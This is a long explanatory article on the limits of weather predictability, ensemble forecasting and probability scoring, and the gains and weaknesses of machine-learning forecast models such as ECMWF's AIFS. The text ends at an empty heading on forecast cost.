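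The equation also shows when the butterfly effect becomes important. With today's starting errors, aε is much larger than b, so thunderstorms have little effect on how fast errors grow. If the starting errors were a tenth as large, b would noticeably speed up error growth in the first few days. Small-scale errors therefore begin to matter somewhere between these two error levels, after forecasters have already gained most of the remaining days. Sun and Zhang, in *A New Theoretical Framework for Understanding Multiscale Atmospheric Predictability*, relate this change in error growth to the two slopes of the atmosphere's energy spectrum.

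When Zhang and colleagues set the starting value of ε to 10^(−10), the curve hardly changed. They conclude that reducing errors below a tenth of today's might gain only hours or even minutes. But this follows almost directly from the form of the equation. Because b stays the same however small the error is, the equation makes even two identical runs drift apart, which cannot happen in a deterministic model. The equation may describe the errors they tested very well, but it cannot show how errors much smaller than those would grow. In the discussion of the 2024 preprint, Shen similarly objected that the equation's adjustable parameters had no physical interpretation.

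Falko Judt, of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, directly tested the effect of a much smaller error. As Hosansky describes it, Judt ran a global model with a 4 km grid for 20 days from observed conditions on a late October day. He treated that run as the true weather, then ran the model again with the starting temperatures changed by around a thousandth of a degree, too little for an ordinary weather station to detect. The two runs stayed close for six days. After 17 days, the second run predicted the first no better than climate averages did.

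This result is strong evidence for diminishing returns. If today's analyses are typically wrong by about one degree, Judt's starting error was about a hundredth of the smaller error that Zhang and colleagues tested. If errors always doubled every 2.4 days, that reduction would extend the limit by 16 days, but Judt's limit was only two or three days longer than theirs. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and measures, and Judt's published limit came from a single pair of runs.

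### Do the models behave like the atmosphere?

Zhang and colleagues also ran a pair of forecasts with a US model on a 3 km grid, which can represent large thunderstorms without a parameterization. The two forecasts diverged at about the same rate as those in ECMWF's 9 km model, although the models use different numerical methods and physics. The researchers take this as a sign that the limit comes from the atmosphere's own dynamics. But they could run only one pair, which covered only ten days. The result supports their account of how errors grow at first, but it could not show when predictability ends.

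In 2020, Žagar and Szunyogh questioned how the study's experiments handled the effect of model error on the growth of forecast uncertainty, and suggested that a simple equation with a few adjustable parameters could estimate the limit. Zhang's group replied in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) that model error is irrelevant to intrinsic predictability, and that the simpler equation did not suit their purpose.

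The reply is correct by definition, since intrinsic predictability assumes a nearly perfect model. But model error still matters when researchers apply the result to real weather. If storms in the model amplify errors too slowly, its runs will stay similar for too long, and researchers will overestimate how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted. Comparing two runs can't reveal this problem, because both have it.

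Agreement between models supports the two-week estimate only if the models do not share the same faults. Even a 3 km grid cannot represent most individual clouds or the turbulence within them. Zhang and colleagues expect better models to include more sources of rapid error growth, which would make two weeks slightly optimistic. They also acknowledge that including the missing processes could instead lengthen the range, a possibility Lorenz raised in 1982. Experiments in which the machine-learning model GraphCast seems to forecast past weather more than 30 days ahead give more reason to take this possibility seriously.

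In 1969, Lorenz also tried a method that does not need a forecast model. He searched weather records for analogues, pairs of dates with similar weather maps, and measured how quickly the weather following one date diverged from the weather following the other. The initial difference between the two maps serves as the starting error, and the records show how it grew in the real atmosphere.

The weakness of this method is that close pairs are very rare. The records were too short to contain any pair that differed by as little as a typical analysis error, so Lorenz had to extrapolate from larger differences by assuming that errors follow the quadratic growth equation. He obtained a doubling time of less than three days. This agrees with his later result from ECMWF's model, which is some evidence that models diverge at about the right rate. It is little evidence of how errors much smaller than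 today's behave, and the ultimate limit depends on that.

### Could the limit be 129 days?

In July 2026 Wei Zhang, Zoltan Toth and four co-authors proposed a limit for weather prediction of 129 days, give or take seven. They argue that earlier estimates had to rely on somewhat arbitrary assumptions about how errors smaller than today's would grow. According to Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?*, they based their estimate on the energy in the atmosphere instead.

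Wei Zhang and Toth begin with an atmosphere whose present state and physical laws are perfectly known. They also assume perfect knowledge of all future large-scale conditions at its boundaries, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Identify a Surprising 129-Day Limit for Predicting the Weather*. If this atmosphere were sealed off, someone could predict it forever. But sunlight keeps entering, and the phases of its photons are random and unknowable. This noise first destroys information at the smallest scales and then spreads to larger ones. Wei Zhang and Toth argue that no information about the starting state survives once sunlight has replaced all the energy in the atmosphere. They estimate this time from the atmosphere's total energy and the radiation flowing in and out.

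Their 129 days are therefore not comparable with the two weeks in the earlier experiments. *La limite de prédiction météorologique serait de... 129 jours* (Adrien, 2026) describes the figure as the longest time the atmosphere could keep a trace of its starting state. It includes the 14 days for which they consider today's forecasts skilful, up to 57 more days of useful forecasts, and another 57 days of increasingly marginal information. Under ideal conditions, a forecast 62 days ahead might be as good as a forecast five days ahead is today.

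The energy argument may give an upper limit, but it does not show that forecasts could approach it. Noise can change a storm's path without replacing the storm's energy. In the shell model of Bandak and colleagues, thermal noise that carried almost none of the flow's energy made the largest eddies unpredictable. If the same happens in the atmosphere, random photons would disturb the smallest motions almost at once, and the resulting errors would grow like any others.

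Also, most of the atmosphere's energy is heat. The winds hold only a small share, and friction removes it much faster than sunlight replaces the atmosphere's total energy. It is unclear why the slower process should determine how far ahead the winds can be forecast. Wei Zhang and his colleagues are working on independent estimates. Until those appear, 129 days is best read as an upper bound, consistent with a practical limit of two or three weeks.

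### From thunderstorms to planetary waves

The two-week limit applies to weather systems thousands of kilometres across. In his 1972 talk, Lorenz noted that errors in the position and strength of low-pressure systems double about every three days, according to *The real butterfly effect*, and that errors in smaller features double faster. Limits from his 1969 model and from the 9 km experiments show how much the range depends on size:

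| Feature or horizontal scale | Approximate limit | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulus clouds | About an hour | Lorenz's 1969 model |
| Features about 10 km across, such as a thunderstorm | Hours | Lorenz's 1969 model |
| Below 200 km | Less than 3 days | Zhang and colleagues |
| Below 400 km | Less than 5 days | Zhang and colleagues |
| Below 1,000 km | Less than 10 days | Zhang and colleagues |
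| Large weather systems outside the tropics | 14–15 days | Zhang and colleagues |
| Largest scales of motion | A few weeks | Lorenz's 1969 model |

The limits from the 9 km model are rough values that Zhang and colleagues read from a graph. In their 2017 abstract, they gave a shorter limit of about two days for scales up to 500 km. The later values fit the theory fairly well at small scales. With a −5/3 spectrum, doubling the size of a feature should make its predictable range about 1.6 times as long, and the increase from 3 to 5 days is a factor of 1.7.

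All these values from the 9 km model are for horizontal wind about 5.5 km up. Zhang and colleagues expect much shorter limits for vertical motion and for how hard it is raining at a given moment. They also expect better starting states to help much less with thunderstorms than with large storm systems. With a perfect observing network, forecasters might know two weeks ahead that a city is likely to have a stormy period, but only hours ahead which neighbourhoods a thunderstorm will hit.

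The limit for large weather systems was about the same in the middle latitudes of both hemispheres and in both winter and summer. The causes seem to differ by season. In the fitted equation, a was larger for the winter case, when strong temperature contrasts feed large storms, and b was larger for the summer case, when thunderstorms are more common. With only one period from each season, the evidence for this difference is suggestive at best.

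Zhang and colleagues did not estimate a limit for the tropics, where even their models may not properly represent the large waves that interact with clouds. In a second study in 2020, Judt found that the tropics stayed predictable for longer than the middle latitudes or the poles. Zhang's team and Judt both studied how long a single forecast can describe the weather at a particular moment. For large, slowly changing patterns, an ensemble can still give better probabilities than climatology after two weeks.

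## What can ensembles predict after a single forecast has failed?

By the third week, a single forecast of temperature about 1.5 km up is worse than climatology, but an ensemble is still better. *Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models* (2021) found this both for ECMWF's physics-based system and for an early machine-learning one. An ensemble stays useful longer because it forecasts probabilities, often for a weekly average or a wide region, rather than one day's weather map. At that range its advantage over climatology is small, and much of it comes from slowly changing conditions in the ocean, the land and the upper atmosphere.

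### How forecasters build an ensemble

Forecasters first estimate how wrong the analysis could be. ECMWF runs its data assimilation several times with slightly altered inputs and uses the differences between the resulting analyses. It then adds singular vectors, the patterns of error that would grow fastest over the next day or two. Purely random changes would work poorly because many of them die away at first, which would leave the forecasts too similar. *The Forecast Skill Horizon* (Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015) describes a system in which one forecast started from the unaltered analysis and 50 others started from the analysis plus different combinations of these changes.

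The next step is to alter the model, since its formulas for clouds and turbulence are uncertain too. Until 2024 ECMWF randomly strengthened or weakened the combined effect of all such formulas. It now varies uncertain quantities within individual formulas. Unlike the old scheme, this conserves moisture and energy locally. ECMWF sets the size of the changes partly by tuning. Haiden and colleagues report that some ensemble members produced rather extreme weather after the November 2024 upgrade, so ECMWF will probably reduce the spread again.

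The computer then runs all the forecasts, and forecasters count the outcomes. If 15 of 50 forecasts predict more than 20 mm of rain in a town, the estimated chance of that much rain is 30%.

In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Epstein proposed using a physical model to forecast probabilities. He wrote equations for the average of each variable and for how the uncertainties in each pair of variables are related. A model with a billion variables has about 5 × 10^17 such relations, far too many to compute. In 1974 Cecil Leith showed that forecasts from a modest random sample of starting states could be used instead, and that about eight forecasts give most of the benefit for estimating the average. NCEP and ECMWF began issuing global ensemble forecasts in late 1992, and Canada followed in 1995. ECMWF began trial ensemble forecasts extending to a month in 2002 and made them a regular service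 in 2004.

### Why the average beats its members

Suppose five members predict temperature anomalies of +8, +4, 0, −2 and −5 °C for a certain day, and the observed anomaly turns out to be +4 °C. The members' squared errors are 16, 0, 16, 36 and 81, which average 29.8. The ensemble mean is +1 °C, and its squared error is only 9. The difference, 20.8, is exactly the variance of the members around their mean. This holds for any set of numbers:

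squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − variance of the members

The squared error of the mean is therefore always lower than the average squared error of the members. One member in the example was exactly right, but nobody could have picked it out beforehand.

Averaging the ensemble hedges between its members' forecasts, but it doesn't extend how far ahead the weather map can be predicted. If half the members send a deep storm north of a town and half send it south, their average is a weak, broad low over the town, which no member predicts. At very long lead times the members are unrelated, and their average is close to climatology. The error of a 50-member mean then approaches 1.01 times the error of climatology, compared with 1.41 times for a single forecast.

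Averaging also raises the anomaly correlation. In an ideal ensemble, where the real weather behaves like one more member, the correlation for the mean of very many members is the square root of the correlation for a single member. The mean therefore falls to the 0.6 threshold only when single members have fallen to 0.36. So an ensemble mean can stay "useful" a day or two longer than a single forecast even if forecasters haven't learned to place storms that much further ahead.

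### How to score a set of probabilities

A probability forecast is reliable if events happen as often as predicted. For example, rain should fall on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A forecast is sharper when its range of predicted outcomes is narrower. Climatology is reliable but not sharp, because it gives the same wide range every year. Forecasters want the sharpest forecast that remains reliable.

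In a reliable ensemble, the error of the mean should on average match the spread of the members. Haiden and colleagues found a very good match for 500 hPa height in the northern winter, but the spread in 850 hPa temperature was too small and the shortfall had grown. They also sorted forecasts by spread to see whether those with more spread had larger errors. Spread was only a moderate guide to error on day 1, but a good one by day 6. Ensembles can therefore help users judge when to trust a medium-range forecast.

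The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures reliability and sharpness together. It takes the predicted probability that the value will be at or below each possible level, compares it with what happened (0 or 1), and adds up the squared differences over all levels. A lower score is better, and a perfect forecast scores zero. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for a finite ensemble:

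CRPS = average distance from the members to the observation − half the average distance between members

The second average covers all ordered pairs, including each member with itself. In the example, the first average is 4.6 °C and the second is 5.12 °C. The CRPS is the first minus half the second, or 4.6 − 2.56 = 2.04 °C. For a single forecast, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error, so the ensemble mean issued as a single forecast would have scored 3 °C. Climatology would have scored about 2.4 °C if anomalies there follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 °C. The ensemble's score is only about 14% better than climatology's, even though one of its members was exactly right.

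### When does an ensemble stop beating climatology?

Buizza and Leutbecher define the forecast skill horizon as the lead time at which an ensemble's CRPS is no longer significantly better than climatology's. They took 107 ECMWF ensemble forecasts from July 2012 to July 2013, each 32 days long, and corrected their average errors using forecasts for the previous 20 years. For climatology they used an ensemble of 100 sequences of past weather. They put the horizon for the weather at a given place and moment at 16 to 23 days, although their results for some fields fall outside that range:

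| Field | Northern hemisphere (days) | Southern hemisphere (days) | Tropics (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hPa height | 21 | 19 | – |
| 850 hPa temperature | 23 | 16.5 | 22 |
| 850 hPa east–west wind | 17 | 15.5 | 21.5 |
| 200 hPa temperature | 28 | 19 | 19.5 |
| 850 hPa temperature, eight-day average | Over 28 | 25 | Over 28 |
| 850 hPa temperature, only features above about 3,000 km | Over 32 | 23 | 26.5 |

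These horizons are longer than the two weeks or so that experiments give for a single, nearly perfect forecast, even though the ensembles started from the much larger errors of 2012. Buizza and Leutbecher do not dispute Lorenz's limit. Part of the difference arises because they use a much lower threshold, counting a forecast as skilful if it beats climatology by any statistically significant amount. They acknowledge that few users could exploit so little skill.

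The horizon also depends on the number of forecasts, because a larger sample can detect a smaller advantage even when the atmosphere is no more predictable. For northern 500 hPa height, the horizon was 21 days with all 107 forecasts but 18.5 days with only 28 forecasts spread over the same year. Without a correction for average errors, the horizon for tropical temperature at 850 hPa fell from 22 days to 12.5.

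Ensembles can also predict the effects of slow influences on the weather after a single forecast has failed. Suppose that sea temperatures shift a region's average by about 1 °C, up or down from year to year, while the daily weather varies by about 5 °C around that average. Two members of an ensemble then typically differ by 7.1 °C, and two days from randomly chosen years by 7.2 °C. These figures are so close that the errors in a twin experiment would seem to have reached their maximum. Yet in a warm year, the chance of a day more than 5 °C above the long-term average is about 21%, instead of the usual 16%. An ensemble can predict that change in the odds long after its members show storms in different places.

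Ensemble skill may extend beyond 23 days. Buizza and Leutbecher cite a 2008 study that estimated a limit of about 45 days for the middle latitudes. It used a coarse model with 1,000 to 10,000 members and a more sensitive measure of the difference from climatology, and it assumed the model was perfect. However, some of the measured skill may come from climate change, since a forecast that gets only the recent warming right will beat a climatology made from the previous 20 years.

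### What carries skill into the third week and beyond

Averaging over time removes some of the weather's unpredictable variation. If a week contains roughly two independent spells of weather, its average has only about 70% as much random variation as a single day, while a slow influence such as a warm ocean keeps its full strength. Buizza and Leutbecher found that each extra day of averaging lengthened the horizon by about half a day. Some of that gain comes from including earlier days, which are easier to predict, but they checked that this did not explain all of it. Averaging over larger areas helped less.

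The Madden–Julian oscillation is probably the most important source of forecast skill between two weeks and two months ahead. It is a region of cloud and heavy rain that moves eastwards through the tropics and returns after about 30 to 60 days. The heat released in the rain sets off waves that alter the weather outside the tropics. ECMWF's 2013 system could predict the oscillation about 27 days ahead, a range that had grown by around a day per year since 2004. Forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, the pressure pattern behind much of Europe's winter weather, improved more slowly, from about 9 days ahead to 13 in a decade. Buizza and Leutbecher report that better forecasts of tropical rain made European forecasts more skilful.

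In winter, strong westerly winds circle the pole in the stratosphere, the layer above the weather. About every other year, these winds collapse and the stratosphere over the pole warms by tens of degrees within days. The disturbance fades slowly and can shift the jet stream below it for weeks, which makes severe cold more likely in northern Europe. Forecasters can seldom predict the collapse more than a week or two ahead, but once it has begun, it gives them useful information about the following month's weather.

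Dry soil heats the air more than wet soil does, because less of the sun's energy goes into evaporating water. Soil can take weeks to dry out or recover its moisture, so a dry spring raises the odds of a hot early summer, mainly in regions where evaporation depends strongly on how wet the ground is.

Sea-surface temperature changes even more slowly. El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years, shifts rainfall and winds over much of the world. Bauer and colleagues say forecasters can predict these temperature changes three to four months ahead. ECMWF's first seasonal system produced a successful six-month forecast of the strong El Niño of 1997–98.

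A good forecast of the ocean does not ensure a good forecast of the weather. ECMWF predicted the change from El Niño to La Niña, its cold counterpart, in 2024, and so expected a busy Atlantic hurricane season. It forecast 23 tropical storms, give or take 4, and about twice the average storm energy. The season brought 18 storms, compared with an average of about 13, but storm energy was only 20% above average. With no strong signal from the Pacific the following winter, ECMWF's seasonal temperature forecast had little skill in most places, although it correctly predicted the extreme warmth in Siberia.

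### How good are forecasts for weeks three to six?

Every day, ECMWF runs a 100-member ensemble forecast extending 46 days ahead. Before 2023, it ran about 50 members twice a week. Its forecasts of warm and cold spells are better than assuming that the previous weeks' weather will continue, especially in winter. For weeks 3 and 4, this advantage has become large only recently. Haiden and colleagues link this to a lack of long-lasting high-pressure systems in recent winters, which made that assumption less accurate than usual.

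ECMWF gets a steadier picture by running each new model on the previous 20 years and scoring its temperature forecasts for week 3. The scores rose substantially between 2005 and 2012, then hardly changed until 2020–21, when they jumped mainly because ECMWF began starting the test forecasts from ERA5 instead of an older reanalysis. They have been flat since. In the summary of its 2025 evaluation, ECMWF likewise mentions signs of improvement two weeks ahead and less improvement in weeks 3 and 4. Progress of a day per decade in the medium range has therefore not brought steady gains in weeks 3 and 4.

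The AI Weather Quest, a competition ECMWF opened in August 2025, tests machine-learning forecasts in real time, so teams cannot tune their models to the weather used to score them. Each week, teams forecast surface temperature, sea-level pressure and rain for days 19–25 and 26–32. For each place, they give the probability that the outcome will fall in each of five ranges that were equally common in the past. The ranked probability skill score compares their errors with those of climatology, which gives every range a 20% probability. According to ECMWF's *Evaluation System*, a score of zero means a forecast has no more skill than climatology.

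Even a low score can reflect a noticeable change in the odds. Suppose a forecaster gives the five ranges, from coldest to warmest, chances of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%, and these chances are reliable. The warmest range is now three times as likely as the coldest, but the expected score is only about 0.08, where a perfect forecast scores 1.

Few models beat climatology. Teams entered 60 models in autumn 2025 and 66 the following winter, though many did not forecast every variable throughout. Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Weather Quest* that five models beat climatology at both lead times in the autumn and seven in the winter, and suggest that teams were improving their systems. A later analysis in ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) makes this less likely, because most of the growth in the number of skilful models came from new entrants, while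 the number among long-standing participants stayed fairly stable. Scores were especially high during the current El Niño–La Niña event and recent heatwaves.

MicroDuet, the leading model in both seasons, uses machine learning to correct errors in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. It was significantly better than that ensemble for all three variables at both lead times. In MicroEnsemble's *AI Weather Quest*, its developers say it doubles the skill that ECMWF's forecast has after the usual corrections. That is a large relative gain, but from a low starting point. The best model that used no physics-based forecast clearly beat ECMWF only for rain. Much of the extra skill at this range therefore seems to come from information that ECMWF's ensemble already contained but did not turn into accurate probabilities.

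In *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), ECMWF's first machine-learning model for forecasting weeks 2 to 6 matched the physics-based ensemble's skill over that full range, using about 200 times less energy per forecast.

### What more members buy

Cheaper forecasts allow larger ensembles, but each added member is worth less than the one before. In a reliable ensemble of M members, both the expected CRPS and the squared error of the ensemble mean are (1 + 1/M) times their value for an unlimited ensemble. Rare events need many more members. The table shows both effects, with an event that has a 2% chance of happening:

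| Members | Excess over the score of an unlimited ensemble | Typical error in the estimated 2% chance (percentage points) | Chance that no member shows the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 4.4 | 82% |
| 50 | 2% | 2.0 | 36% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.4 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.4 | Practically zero |

Going from 50 to 100 ensemble members doubles the computing but improves the average score by only 1%. For a rare event with a 2% chance, it cuts the probability that no member predicts the event from 36% to 13%. Halving the error in the event's estimated chance takes four times as many members.

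Experiments show the same pattern. *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026) tested ensembles of up to 90 members on unusual heat, cold and rain. Average scores largely stopped improving at 20 to 30 members, while forecasts of the 95th percentile kept improving. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024) used a machine-learning model to run up to 7,424 members, and its average scores had largely settled by 58. On extreme weather, going from 10 to 1,340 members helped more than going from 58 to 7,424, although both steps multiply the computing by about 130.

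Adding members to an ensemble cannot correct an error that all of them share. If a model produces heavy rain too rarely, 10,000 runs will estimate the probability of heavy rain precisely, but the estimate will be too low. If ECMWF's 100-member ensemble were reliable, an unlimited number of members would improve its average score by only about 1%. MicroDuet's much larger gain came from correcting the forecasts ECMWF had already made.

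## What have machine-learning models added, and at what cost?

In the medium range, the errors of ECMWF's machine-learning model are typically 5–15% smaller than those of its physics-based model, and its rain forecasts gain up to a day of lead time. These gains came roughly three years after the first competitive machine-learning models. Each forecast also needs far less computing. But researchers trained the model on reanalysis, and every forecast still starts from an analysis made with a physics-based model. The machine-learning model also tends to make storms too weak.

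### Training on past weather

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations that depend on millions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. To train one for weather forecasting, researchers give it the state of the atmosphere at a past moment, but not the equations of motion, and compare its output with the reanalysis for six hours later. They adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the difference, then repeat this with other dates.

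*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes how ECMWF trains its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). AIFS uses the present state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier to calculate the state six hours ahead. Each state includes wind, temperature, humidity and height at 13 pressure levels, along with surface conditions. The first phase of training used ERA5 data for 1979–2022 and took 260,000 steps, each with 16 examples.

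A ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps, each starting from the result of the one before, so the network soon has to work from its own imperfect output. To prepare AIFS for this, ECMWF gave it a second phase of training on forecasts that lengthened from 6 to 72 hours, using ECMWF's regular analyses for 2016–2022.

A network that isn't built to obey physical laws can predict impossible weather. An earlier version of AIFS sometimes predicted negative rain, or more convective rain than total rain. Moldovan and colleagues added a final step that sets negative rain to zero and calculates convective rain as a fraction of the total. The new version's rain forecasts stayed accurate about a day longer than those of both the old version and the physics-based model. When the researchers retrained it without the rule against negative total rain, its scores for summer 2023 were about the same as the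 old version's, so most of the improvement in rain forecasts came from that rule.

### Why forecasts still start from a physics-based analysis

AIFS replaces the forecast model but not data assimilation. Its ensemble starts from the same analysis as the physics-based forecast. In both training and forecasting, the current version uses observations only indirectly, through ERA5 and ECMWF's regular analyses, which both depend on a physics-based model.

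This makes AIFS sensitive to changes in the physics-based system. In 2026 ECMWF prepared an upgrade that made its analysis more accurate. But Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that when the first version of AIFS started from the new analysis, its errors in surface temperature rose by up to 20%. They removed nearly all of this increase by training the next version partly on several months of the new analyses. The network seems to have adapted to the particular errors and peculiarities of the old analysis as well as to the weather.

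An earlier upgrade had caused another fault, called "rain pox" in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026). After the starting values for soil moisture changed, the model forecast blobs of rain far from any weather system. Rain makes soil wet, so the two occur together in the training data, and the network had learned to predict rain from wet soil. ECMWF corrected the starting values and gave soil moisture less weight in training, which also slightly improved the scores.

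### From the first models to daily forecasts

Pinnington dates the first competitive global machine-learning model to February 2022, when Ryan Keisler's network came close to the main US forecast using a grid spacing of one degree (about 110 km). Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast followed, both published in 2023. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) reports that these models were about as accurate as ECMWF's single forecast and used negligible computing power. In December 2024 Google DeepMind introduced GenCast, an ensemble model with skill comparable to ECMWF's ensemble.

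ECMWF made AIFS part of its regular service on 25 February 2025 and added an AIFS ensemble on 1 July. It launched version 2 of both on 12 May 2026, with its first machine-learning forecasts of ocean waves and snow cover (ECMWF, 2026). On the same day it stopped running GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two other outside models that it had been testing.

Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, report that two newer systems, NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 and Google DeepMind's Functional Generative Networks, have adopted the AIFS ensemble's training method. According to Haiden and Chevallier, ECMWF's advisory committee found AIFS about as good as several other machine-learning models. The gains therefore don't depend on one particular design.

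### How large are the gains?

The size of the advantage over ECMWF's physics-based system depends on the forecast and the score:

| Forecast | Advantage of AIFS |
|---|---|
| Most variables, medium range | Errors 5–15% smaller |
| Rain, medium range | Errors about 10% smaller, worth half a day to a day |
| 500 hPa height and 850 hPa temperature, northern hemisphere, 2023 | 12–24 hours, by anomaly correlation |
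| Ensemble scores above the surface | Up to 25% better |
| Wave height, version 2 | Errors about 10% smaller |

In ECMWF's 2025 evaluation, machine-learning models led by only about a third of a day. The 12–24 hour figure comes from a comparison with the 2023 physics-based model, which predates the large upgrade of November 2024. That upgrade probably explains part of the difference.

AIFS also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones much better than the physics-based model does. It can handle some weather unlike anything in its training data. For example, Moldovan and colleagues report that it predicted the record snowfall on the US Gulf Coast in January 2025 ten days ahead, earlier than the physics-based model did. One storm is little evidence of how reliable such early warnings are.

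### Storms that are too weak

AIFS has a grid spacing of 31 km, compared with 9 km for the physics-based model. The coarser grid leaves out detail in mountains, coastlines and storms. In April 2025, Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to the southern Alps. Lang and Magnusson found that both models' ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but predicted too little rain, and that AIFS was further from the observed amounts.

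AIFS also makes tropical cyclones too weak, so its intensity errors are generally larger than those of the physics-based model. Dacre (2026) likewise reports that machine-learning models predicted the tracks of storms outside the tropics about as well as physics-based models did, but underestimated their strongest winds and predicted central pressures that were too high. For the Indian monsoon, *GraphCast Skill and Systematic Biases in Indian Summer Monsoon Forecasts* (2026) reports that GraphCast's predicted rainfall had only about 63% of the variance over time that satellites measured.

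The evidence on wind near the ground conflicts. ECMWF's advisory committee considered AIFS better, especially over Europe and on flat terrain. But when Kocsis and Baran compared the two ensembles at 9,246 weather stations around the world from July to November 2025, the physics-based one was substantially better at every lead time. After they statistically corrected both ensembles using recent observations, most of the difference disappeared, and what remained was significant mainly at short lead times. Much of the AIFS ensemble's disadvantage was therefore systematic error that forecasters can correct. The committee may also have relied more on the single forecast, which does well on average error because it is smooth.

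A finer grid does not automatically solve the problem. *Varda-single-1.0* (2026) describes a machine-learning model with a 1 km grid for Switzerland. Its wind forecasts for six hours ahead had larger squared errors than the baseline forecast over most of the area.

### Why training on squared error blurs the forecast

Most early models, and the single version of AIFS, came from training that minimised the average squared error. Suppose that 20 mm of rain will fall on one of two neighbouring towns, with equal chances, and none on the other. A forecast that puts all 20 mm on one town is exactly right half the time. The other half of the time it is wrong by 20 mm at both towns, once for the rain that did not come and once for the rain it missed. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The average sum of squared errors is

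½ × 0 + ½ × (20² + 20²) = 400

A forecast of 10 mm for each town is always wrong by 10 mm at both, so its squared errors add up to 10² + 10² = 200. Training on squared error therefore favours this forecast, even though 10 mm cannot fall in both towns.

The same applies to whole weather maps. Let A be the typical size of the real anomalies, F the typical size of the forecast anomalies and r the anomaly correlation. Then

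squared error = F² + A² − 2 × F × A × r

For a given correlation r between forecast and real features, the error is smallest when the forecast strength F equals r × A, where A is the real strength. If the forecast of small eddies has a correlation of only 0.2 with the real ones, the error is smallest when the predicted eddies have a fifth of their real strength. Correlations fall first at small scales and then at larger ones, so the best forecast by this measure becomes smoother with lead time. Moldovan and colleagues point out that training AIFS on forecasts of up to 72 hours added to the blurring.

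Smoothing can produce an improvement as large as the one ECMWF reports. When forecast and observed anomalies have a correlation of 0.8, scaling down the forecast anomalies to the size that minimizes the error lowers the root-mean-square error by 5%. At a correlation of 0.6, it lowers the error by 11%. Scaling all the anomalies equally does not change the anomaly correlation, but smoothing that removes mainly small, unpredictable features raises it.

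### Training for realistic forecasts

One remedy is to change the measure of error. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) separates errors in the strength of weather features from errors in their position, so that weakening the features no longer lowers the total error. Further training with this measure improved GraphCast's effective resolution, roughly the smallest scale at which a forecast has realistic detail, from 1,250 km to 160 km. It also improved the model's predictions of cyclone strength and extreme winds.

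The AIFS ensemble instead uses the CRPS, the probability score that takes the members' average distance to the observation and subtracts half their average distance from each other. In the example of the two towns, suppose half the members of a large ensemble put the 20 mm on one town and half on the other. At either town, the members are on average 10 mm from the observation and 10 mm from each other, so the score is 10 − 5 = 5 mm. If every member predicts 10 mm for both towns, the average distance to the observation is still 10 mm but the members do not differ, so this blurred forecast scores 10 mm, which is twice as bad.

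ECMWF trains its AIFS ensemble by running the network twice from the same state, with different random noise inside it, and calculating the score from the two results. In daily use, different noise gives each member a different forecast. GenCast uses diffusion, which starts each step from random noise and refines it over many passes through the network. The AIFS ensemble needs only one pass per step, and Lang and Magnusson report that it was also more accurate than diffusion models in tests.

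For several variables above the surface, the members of the first version of the AIFS ensemble still differed from one another by more than their errors justified. Lang and Magnusson think the likely cause is that AIFS starts from the same altered states as the physics-based ensemble, and these states are probably too varied for a model with smaller errors.

### How much of the gain is better prediction?

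Bonavita and Geer (2025), in *Forecast verification using Information and Noise*, divide the forecast error into two parts. Information error is the part of the real anomaly pattern that the forecast misses. Noise error comes from forecast features that are unrelated to the real pattern. With the same symbols as above,

information error = A − F × r (ignoring the sign)

noise error = F × √(1 − r²)

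The squares of the two add up to the squared total error. The table compares three forecasts when real anomalies have a typical size of 100 m. The first has anomalies of realistic size and a correlation of 0.6:

| Forecast | Information error (m) | Noise error (m) | Total error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic single forecast | 40 | 80 | 89 |
| The same forecast with all anomalies cut to 60% | 64 | 48 | 80 |
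| Average of a very large, ideal ensemble of such forecasts | 40 | 49 | 63 |

Cutting the anomalies lowers the total error but leaves less information in the forecast. The ensemble average keeps the information of a single member and removes noise. Bonavita and Geer (2026), in *Separating the signal from the noise*, found the same in ECMWF's real ensemble, where the average had the same information error as the individual altered members. A network trained on squared error produces something close to an ensemble average, so comparing its total error with that of a single physics-based forecast makes the network look better than it is.

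Researchers can also detect smoothing from the energy spectrum. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) compares the kinetic energy of forecast and real winds at each wavelength and finds the wavelength at which the forecast begins to lose energy. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) shows that GraphCast's forecasts grow blurrier as they run, while FourCastNet 3's forecasts keep a realistic spectrum.

Smoothing cannot explain the whole advantage of AIFS, because its ensemble members are much less smooth than its single forecast and the ensemble still beats the physics-based one on most scores. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) gives further evidence from a hybrid, in which ECMWF's physics-based model is steered towards the AIFS forecast for waves longer than about 2,000 km. Outside the tropics, the hybrid was almost as good as the single AIFS forecast, although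 the physics-based model still supplied all the finer detail. Most of the AIFS advantage there therefore comes from predicting the large-scale flow better. In the tropics, AIFS was about a day ahead of the hybrid, so it also seems to predict smaller features better there.

Version 2 of the single forecast is somewhat less smooth. Clare and colleagues report that its more realistic air motions did not directly improve its scores. Average error is a poor measure of this kind of progress.

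### What does a forecast cost?

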